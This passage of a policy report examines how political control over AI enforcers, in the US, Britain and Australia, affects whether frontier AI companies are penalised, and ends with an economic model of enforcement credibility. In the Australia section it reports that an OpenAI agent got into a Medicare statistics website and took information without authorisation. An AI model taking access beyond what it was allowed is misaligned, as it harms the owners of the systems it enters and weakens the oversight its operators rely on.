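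Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a six-to-three majority, started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that the president needs subordinates to help carry out the laws and cannot answer for those he cannot dismiss. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges them in-house, and sues them in court. Roberts counted all of this as executive power, so the commissioners had to be removable at will. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

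Roberts's main practical argument was that if one elected person controls enforcement, voters know whom to blame when it goes wrong. That argument supports presidential control of enforcement priorities better than it supports control of a case against one company, but the Court did not separate the two. It placed the choice of whom to sue at the core of executive authority. In *Krieger*, Canada's Supreme Court took almost the opposite view of criminal charges.

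Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials, that its framers held varied views, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also complained that the majority had left its exceptions undefined. The ABA Journal quotes her calling the majority's reasoning a "half-baked theory of executive power" and reports that she predicted chaos. Her complaint about exceptions is hard to dismiss, because the Court made an exception the same day.

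### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 Trump had also tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He cited allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

The immediate reason was that Trump had not given Cook notice and a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The hearing could be entirely in writing, but she needed a chance to answer the charges. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Court also said that a cause for removal must imply that a governor is unfit for the post, and that wanting a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or serious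 enough.

The Court then upheld the governors' protection from dismissal, although the government had not challenged it. It reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had placed beyond full presidential control. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

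People usually defend an independent central bank on practical grounds. A president who could dismiss its governors might push for low interest rates before an election, so investors would doubt any promise to control inflation. The same reasoning could support an independent AI enforcer, because its promise to treat companies alike means little if a president can replace it. But the Court relied on history, and AI regulation has no such history to draw on. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, concludes that an AI agency would not receive the Federal Reserve's protection from presidential removal, even though he considers regulating AI more important than the Federal Reserve's work.

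### What Congress could still protect

Congress can probably no longer protect the heads of a full AI regulator from dismissal by the president. An agency that enforced rules as the EU's AI Office does would be doing work that the Court called executive. Having several commissioners instead of one director would not help, since the FTC had five and they still lost their protection.

A body that only investigates has a better chance of independence from the president. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress, so Congress might be able to protect the head of an institute that tested models and published the results. The institute could not fine anyone, but a public finding that a model was dangerous would make it harder for a political enforcer to ignore the problem. It is less clear that the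 institute could force a company to hand over a model, because a compulsory demand looks more like executing the law.

Congress could also require the regulator to ask a federal judge for every fine or order. Federal judges serve for life, so a president who wanted to punish a company would have to persuade someone he could not dismiss. This would not prevent leniency, because a judge cannot rule on a case that the regulator never brings. Letting injured people sue the developer would help with those cases. The Court also left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal, so the same protection might be upheld for a tribunal that imposes AI penalties.

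The position of ordinary staff is more uncertain. The Court did not rule on civil service protections in *Slaughter*, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the ruling's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees. The administration is already moving in that direction with Schedule Policy/Career, a policy completed in February 2026 that would let it strip civil service protections from about 50,000 career officials who influence policy. Mukunda warns that if the policy survives a court challenge, an official who finds a favoured company's model unsafe could lose their job for saying so.

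The Congressional Research Service suggests several procedural limits on a commission. The Senate could refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. These limits all make it harder for an agency to act. That could restrain a president who wanted to target a company, but it would help one who wanted to protect it, since he could leave seats empty and the agency would lack the quorum to open a case. Transparency rules would work better against leniency. Congress has long set procedures for agencies, and the Court has never questioned its general right to do so. Congress could therefore probably require an AI regulator to publish its reasons for closing a case and a log of its contacts with the White House.

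Under *Slaughter*, a president can still choose not to intervene in enforcement. Since the 1970s, most administrations have limited which White House staff may talk to the Justice Department about particular cases. A president could adopt the same policy for an AI regulator, much as British ministers accept the Shawcross doctrine, but the next president could drop it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion that Congress gave agencies wide powers on the understanding that they would be partly independent, and might not have done so otherwise. If Congress now wants to take those powers back, it will probably need enough votes to override a presidential veto. Legislators drafting an AI law at least know in advance that the president will control any regulator they create, which is a reason to define its powers narrowly.

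### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on those two uses, arguing that Claude was not safe for either.

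The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

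The Pentagon was a customer in this dispute and had no safety rule to enforce. It could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. The ban on dealing with other contractors went much further and worked as a penalty. It was also a plain case of specific direction, because the president and a cabinet member publicly chose both the company and the punishment. Anthropic accused them of punishing it for criticism, whereas in most of the cases discussed so far the danger was that ministers would protect a company.

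Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, as the statutes required. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first statute.

Her main evidence was how little the government had to support its claim of danger. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions she was reviewing. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the military was using it, but Anthropic had no such access. The government backed away from that argument and also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic,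 which it based partly on the company's comments to the press.

The government's behaviour did not fit its stated fear either. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat. The Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after the ban and told it the two sides were "very close". The judge permanently blocked this designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to the technology news site MeriTalk.

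Thayer (2026), writing for the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge had underestimated the Pentagon's problem. A military that depends on a supplier for critical work needs to know that the supplier will not limit lawful uses. That is a sound reason not to sign a contract that limits them, but a weaker reason for the designation, because Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

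On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic said this covered only hostile actors. The majority found no requirement of bad intent, so "deny" could simply mean refusing permission. It focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority also thought it owed the Pentagon more deference on national security.

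Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She pointed out that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that the Pentagon could now threaten any supplier whose licence it dislikes.

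The two courts applied different statutes, which could explain their different results, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. The appeals court found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts also treated the opacity of AI differently. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that Claude's unpredictability could help justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to justify a designation, every developer of a large model qualifies as a risk, and the Pentagon can choose which one to punish.

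On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, one designation is blocked and the other remains in effect.

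Courts are most useful against harsh treatment, but even then they can be slow. Anthropic waited six months for its first final ruling. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A smaller developer might have given in. As in the BAE case, judges were reluctant to question the government's claims about national security, and a president can raise national security in a dispute with almost any leading AI company.

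### The White House Accord

The federal government's main safety arrangement with AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump signed with them on 29 September 2026. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord's name covers ordinary AI too, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

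On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Auditors hired by the companies will therefore be the first to check compliance. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and these auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards are settled. A voluntary commitment also carries no legal penalty of its own. The FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but the president can now fire its commissioners at will. Whether a company faces consequences for ignoring the accord may depend largely on how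 the president feels about that company.

### Who would decide to block a model

In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, took this as a warning about any federal regulator. He noted that the main proposals all put AI oversight under an official whom the president can dismiss. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that could block a model's release. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until the country has a new cabinet agency for AI. The Treasury wants an industry body, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, that would report to a Treasury official.

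Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

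In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The accusation is worth taking seriously because leading companies can afford to comply with rules that would hold back smaller rivals, but the waiting period would mainly slow companies like Anthropic.

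| Proposal | Who could stop a model | How the president could affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | He could prevent the request but not dictate the ruling |
| Amodei's plan | The government, for risky training | He could direct or dismiss the officials, unless Congress required a court's approval |
| Thune's office | A federal office, before release | He could dismiss its head |
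| Sanders's agency | Congress at first, through the pause | He could dismiss the agency's head once the pause ended |
| Gadinis's standards board | Nobody directly | He would have no official to dismiss |

A court protects a developer well against a hostile president, and Anthropic has obvious reasons to want that protection. But "imminent" catastrophe is difficult to prove before a model causes harm, and a president who favoured the developer could decline to go to court. Thune's office could act earlier and on weaker evidence. That is better for safety if the office's head is honest, but worse if the president uses the office to hold back a critic's product. Amodei's waiting period has an advantage over both because it would apply without an official deciding anything about a particular company.

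Gadinis would bypass federal officials by having an independent board write the safety standard and auditors check that developers meet it. His model is accounting, where the profession set up an international committee in London in 1973 to write standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee reformed, and in 2001 a new board took over that was separate from the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

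This would give the people who write the standard considerable independence from the White House. The history also shows that such a board depends on outside pressure. The accountants reformed because a powerful regulator pressed them to, and companies follow accounting standards because regulators require it. After *Slaughter*, the SEC's independence is in doubt. An auditor could report that a developer had failed the AI standard, but the developer could still release its model unless a law, an insurer or a large customer imposed serious consequences for failing.

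### Enforcement by the states

*Slaughter* applies only to the federal government. States can still create enforcers that neither the president nor their own governor can dismiss, and two states with laws on the most powerful models already rely on such enforcers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. Only the California Attorney General can sue a company for breaking these rules, and a court can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and lets the New York Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million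 for later ones.

Voters elect the Attorney General in both California and New York. A California governor who wants to keep AI companies in the state can argue with the Attorney General about a case but, unlike Trudeau in Canada, cannot replace the Attorney General. However, an elected Attorney General is also a politician, who may want to become governor and may sue an unpopular company to win votes or leave one alone to attract donations. The penalties are also small relative to the size of the companies. New York's new office has less protection because it is part of the financial regulator, whose head is appointed by the governor.

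In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Anthropic's leaked bill would have overridden some state laws. The company said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

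The case for a single national law is reasonable, since a developer releases the same model in every state and fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Mukunda accepts this but says the argument is only credible if the federal rules are good enough to make state rules unnecessary. It also depends on who enforces the federal rules. Under *Slaughter*, if Congress replaces state enforcement with a federal agency, the only enforcers left will be officials the president can dismiss, a power he does not have over state enforcers.

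Congress does not have to combine the two changes. It could write one set of national rules and let state Attorneys General enforce them alongside a federal agency, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. Companies would face one standard, and a president who wanted to protect a company would have to persuade fifty Attorneys General not to sue. A president might argue that this arrangement also takes away executive power, and *Slaughter* gives that argument some support. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes AI legislation more likely, but Transformer pointed out in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that a bill would still need Trump's signature.

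## Britain and Australia: new powers over frontier AI companies

Britain and Australia can still create an AI enforcer whose head the government cannot dismiss at will, which *Trump v. Slaughter* has largely prevented in the United States. In autumn 2026 both governments proposed new powers over frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, while also hoping that AI would bring investment and growth. Neither has settled how much say ministers will have in individual cases. Two recent disputes involving existing British regulators suggest what an AI enforcer there could expect.

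### A new chair for the competition authority

In January 2025 the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and investigates anti-competitive conduct. He had served less than half his five-year term. Ministers were pressing regulators for ideas to raise economic growth, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had told investors in October 2024 that he would make the competition regulators take growth seriously. Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, became interim chair. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said Bokkerink had recognised that it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

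Nobody accused Bokkerink of misconduct, and he officially stepped down. For-cause removal rules give a chair little protection unless the chair resists pressure to resign.

The CMA soon became quicker and more accommodating to business. In February it promised to complete initial reviews of straightforward mergers in 25 working days instead of 35. The government also used a "strategic steer" to ask it to give growth and investment more weight, and consulted on a draft before finalising the steer in May. The steer gave general direction openly, whereas replacing the chair signalled much more vaguely that ministers might remove people whose attitude they disliked.

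It is harder to show that the change of chair affected a particular case. In March 2025, after considering the question for more than a year, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The campaign group Foxglove complained that the decision came within weeks of the arrival of Gurr, a former Amazon executive. But the CMA had reached the same result on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in autumn 2024, when Bokkerink was still chair. In October 2025, under Gurr, it also gave Apple and Google a legal status that lets it impose special rules of conduct on them, a decision one would not expect under a chair appointed to protect big technology companies.

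### Ofcom, X and Washington

A year later ministers pushed another regulator in the opposite direction. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 12 January Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation into X. Under the Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said publicly that the investigation must not take months.

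Kendall's comments were a mild form of specific direction. She did not tell Ofcom what to find, but she condemned one named company and demanded speed, so officials could guess which result she would prefer. She had a reasonable defence, since the pictures were spreading every day, which made delay harmful, and she spoke in public, where X and MPs could answer her.

Sarah Rogers, a senior US State Department official, said that nothing was off the table if Britain banned X, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, threatened legislation to sanction Starmer and Britain. Much like the European Commission when it faces tariff threats, Ofcom was therefore handling a case against one company that could harm the whole country. Within days X announced restrictions on Grok's editing of pictures of real people, and Ofcom said its investigation would continue.

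Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, seems to have had this dispute in mind in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said he was proud "to stand up to the richest man in the world", alongside the Secretary of State. A minister can fairly take credit for passing a law, but taking credit for confronting a company under investigation is riskier because it helps the company argue that the case against it is political.

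### Testing models from the prime minister's department

The British government's main source of expertise on frontier models is the AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities. Until July 2026 it belonged to the technology department. Andy Burnham's new government then abolished that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to the government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*, the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and getting public bodies to use AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would "unlock the opportunities" that AI offers for growth. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

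The Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the reorganisation a mistake, partly because it split one department's work across three. Ministers put the people who test the models in the department that leads on adoption, under a minister who also works for the business department. The split could have helped to insulate enforcement if they had put safety and promotion in separate departments.

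So far this matters less than it might, because the institute cannot punish anyone. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) points out that the institute "is not a regulator" and depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies do not have to show it their models before release, tell it about incidents, or act if it thinks a model is dangerous.

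Ministers therefore have to ask for access. In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with AI developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks included a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. The talks succeeded, and the institute was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a minister who has just asked Google for access is badly placed to penalise it a month later. A legal right of access would largely solve this problem, and the committee lists the lack of one among ten gaps in Britain's safety rules.

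An enforcer would also need test results that ministers had not influenced. The institute is one of four bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release that describes the institute's testing and includes the hope that AI will "drive good growth and reindustrialisation". A government body can properly share a press release with its minister, but it would be a problem if the institute also had to clear an unwelcome test result with the minister before an enforcer could see it. A rule requiring the institute to send results to the enforcer and the minister at the same time would prevent that.

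In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, and the inspectorate's later history also supports separating their roles. The first inspectors could make rules and sit as magistrates, so they helped to write the law, investigated mill owners and tried them. In 1844, Parliament took away their powers to make rules and try cases.

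### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water from cyber attacks. It relies on existing regulators for much of this work. For example, data centre operators and other technology providers would have to send the relevant regulator a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government's National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the notifications.

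On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that he was considering how to use the bill against AI risks, including the risk that people lose control of a system. A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again.

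Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. She wrote that it would give the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models, and that politicians could then sanction companies that refused. In her reading, a developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model, even in a product that someone else had built on a freely available version. Smith is a critic of the clause, but her account is compatible with the narrower description, because a government that wants to investigate incidents at companies based abroad may well ask for wide powers to do it.

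If Smith is right that politicians could apply the sanctions, ministers would have a direct role in enforcement decisions, which they do not have when Ofcom investigates X. The government plans to consult the industry and then set out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers draft under powers in an act. Parliament can normally accept or reject such regulations but not amend them. If the rules that keep ministers out of individual cases appear only in regulations, a later minister can propose replacing them without a new act.

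The amendment also arrived late. Smith complained that 26 October would probably be the only real chance for either house to examine it. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. That is more scrutiny than she expected, but still little for a power over some of the world's most valuable companies.

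Ministers can reasonably argue for keeping some of this power in emergencies, when they may have intelligence that a regulator lacks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also says that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. That argument supports political control of the rules, but not of findings about whether a particular developer hid an incident.

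A Labour MP proposed going further. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems they use, in an emergency. The committee also lists the lack of a power to halt a model as one of its ten gaps. Someone should probably have this power, and a minister could use it faster than a court. But Sobel's text names only "the Secretary of State", which in British law normally means any minister of that rank. A prime minister could therefore move the power from a security minister to one who is trying to attract data centre investors, without asking Parliament to change the act.

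Britain's dependence on foreign developers adds to the pressure for leniency. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but safety law can be only part of the explanation, because Britain has no law on frontier AI safety and companies still delayed or withheld releases there. Developers can therefore keep a product out of Britain, and one under investigation could threaten to do so. Ministers would see that threat as a danger to growth and to security, since the government now uses frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems. Two trials had dealt with 1,352 such weaknesses by October, according to Narayan.

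The committee argues that safety and growth support each other because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. This is probably true over several years and across the whole industry. It is less useful to a minister deciding a single case, because the loss of an investment would be immediate and easy to see, while the loss of public trust from dropping the case would be gradual and hard to trace.

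### How a breach in June led Australia to plan a regulator

Australia's plans owe more to a single incident. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for statistics on the national health insurance scheme. It took information without authorisation. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that this was too slow, and the company apologised.

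Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effect on government systems minor but the delay and the agent's unauthorised access "completely unacceptable", White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. It was not clear whether anyone had broken an Australian law, so the government could criticise OpenAI but had no obvious rule to enforce against it.

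On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that would enforce new legal standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place while they develop a model and after they release it
- identify and manage serious risks, and let outsiders evaluate their models
- publish a safety framework
- quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions

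The government said penalties would be "significant" but gave no figures. Neither ABC News nor White reports a decision on whether the regulator will be a separate body, which minister will be accountable for it, or who can appoint and dismiss its head. White says the regulator will work with Australia's AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. The government set up that institute inside the industry department, so the regulator may have to rely on evidence from a department that exists to help industry.

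### A review that wants both penalties and investment

On the day of the announcement, the government also published a review of the breach, written by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* makes 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all.

The review judges OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, but calls its later cooperation constructive. It argues that the market rewards developers for building more capable systems quickly, so regulation should give them equally strong reasons to be safe, "backed by meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It recommends that the government consider requiring companies to report safety incidents within a fixed time.

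The second recommendation is that the government continue to encourage frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. The stated aim is to "maximise leverage" over them. This reasoning has some merit, because a regulator can more easily fine a company that has offices and computers in the country, and a company with local engineers can answer questions faster than one that has to pass them to staff in San Francisco.

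But a company that invests in Australia also gains leverage over the government. Once it has local employees and a large training centre, it can warn that a heavy penalty would endanger jobs or the next centre, and ministers will want to listen. SNC-Lavalin's influence in Canada came largely from its Montreal headquarters and its thousands of employees. Attracting frontier companies may therefore give an independent enforcer more power over them while making ministers more reluctant to see that power used. If the review's reasoning is right, it is also a reason to keep ministers away from enforcement decisions.

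The review's first recommendation is that the government work with OpenAI's Australian Taskforce and explore staff exchanges with frontier companies. This carries a risk of capture. Officials badly need the companies' knowledge, since developers know most about how their models behave. An official seconded to OpenAI would learn a great deal but should not investigate the company afterwards, and an OpenAI engineer on loan to the government should not see the government's file on a competitor.

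### The Office of AI and the eSafety Commissioner

Australia already has two models for its new regulator. One is the Office of AI, which Albanese's government set up inside PM&C on 15 July 2026, before it knew about the breach. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office is responsible for designing and legislating an Australian AI standard, which will set energy and water requirements for large data centres, and for helping to "unlock AI training in Australia". The office works closely with the industry minister.

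The other model is the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces online safety law, including the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The government created the post in 2015, and its powers now come from the Online Safety Act 2021. ABC News presents the planned AI regulator as the Commissioner's successor in the field.

| | Office of AI | eSafety Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | A team in the prime minister's department | A separate office under an act of parliament |
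| Main work | Writing the AI standard and encouraging AI training | Enforcing online safety law |
| What ministers may direct | Anything its staff do | General matters only |
| Removing the head | Ordinary rules for public servants | For listed reasons, such as misbehaviour |
| Large penalties | No role | Asks a court to impose them |

The Office of AI can reasonably write the standard, which is a policy job. Letting it also enforce the standard would be a mistake, because that would recreate the conflict in South Korea's science ministry.

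The eSafety model is considerably better but has weaknesses. The communications minister appoints the Commissioner for up to five years and may reappoint them, as with Julie Inman Grant in 2022, so a first-term Commissioner has a reason to please the minister. Most of the Commissioner's staff formally belong to the communications regulator, so the office does not fully control its own resources.

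The Commissioner's dispute with X also shows how a court can limit political influence on enforcement. In April 2024 Inman Grant ordered X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church, and X refused to hide them from users outside Australia. While the dispute was before the Federal Court, Albanese called Musk an "arrogant billionaire". In May the court declined to extend a temporary order against X, and in June the Commissioner dropped the case. Albanese's remark may or may not have encouraged her to persist, but the judge did not have to consider his opinion. That independence is the advantage of asking a court for penalties. White reports that the AI regulator could impose penalties itself, so how the law divides that power between the regulator and the court will matter a great deal.

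If the new law had been in force in June 2026, with a regulator modelled on the eSafety Commissioner, the regulator would have had to decide whether OpenAI's delay of about three months broke the duty to report. At the time, the Office of AI was trying to expand AI training in Australia. The ban on specific directions would have prevented the minister from telling the regulator to drop the case. But if the regulator had quietly accepted an apology and dropped the case itself, the ban would not have helped anyone find out why. The law would also have to require the regulator to publish its reasons for dropping a serious case, much as Australia's Attorney General must publish directions to the federal prosecutor.

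## Whether independence makes enforcement more credible and more accurate

Ministers who write AI safety rules usually promise to enforce them, and most probably mean it. Companies may still doubt the promise because they can see that the minister will have reasons to break it after a breach. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce beforehand differs from the best one to carry out afterwards. The usual remedy is to give enforcement decisions to someone the minister can't control. In theory this works well under certain conditions, but the statistical evidence is weaker than supporters of independent regulators tend to suggest.

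### Why companies may doubt a sincere minister

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account of the problem. In its example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it won't pay for flood defences. People know that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. Economists have since applied the idea to inflation, taxes and bank regulation, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains.

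An AI safety rule can fail in the same way. Suppose it costs a company $4 million to test a model properly, and the penalty for skipping the tests is $10 million. Skipping them does $5 million worth of harm to the public. If the company were sure it would be penalized, it would do the tests because they cost less than the penalty.

Suppose the company has skipped the tests and the harm is done. A penalty would gain the minister 1 by upholding the law but lose the minister 3, because the company would postpone a data centre. The minister is 2 better off forgiving the company, so the minister does. The company foresees this and skips the tests, because it would gain 4 by skipping them and nothing by running them.

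The public suffers a harm of 5 that a binding promise would have prevented. The minister would have lost nothing by making the promise, because the company would have complied and there would have been no breach to punish.

Nobody in this example is corrupt or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stressed that a policymaker can take the whole future into account, choose the best action at every moment, and still do worse than one who follows a fixed rule. By the time the minister has a case to decide, this company has already made its choice. The minister's mistake, if it is one, is to ignore how expecting a penalty affects what companies do beforehand.

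### What changes when someone else decides

Suppose the minister hands the decision to an enforcer who also gains 1 from upholding the law but has no data centre to lose. The enforcer would impose the penalty. The company knows this, so it does the tests, and delegation changes the outcome without anyone being fined.

This works only if the minister can't take the decision back. After a breach, the minister would still be 2 better off if the enforcer dropped the case, and so would give up as much as 2 to replace or pressure the enforcer. An enforcer whom the minister can dismiss at will is therefore hardly more credible than the minister. For-cause removal and a duty to publish directions help because the minister has to give up more to interfere. In this example, protections that required the minister to give up 3 would be enough. They would not be enough if the data centre were worth 30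 to the minister, and AI companies can offer some of the largest investments a minister will ever see.

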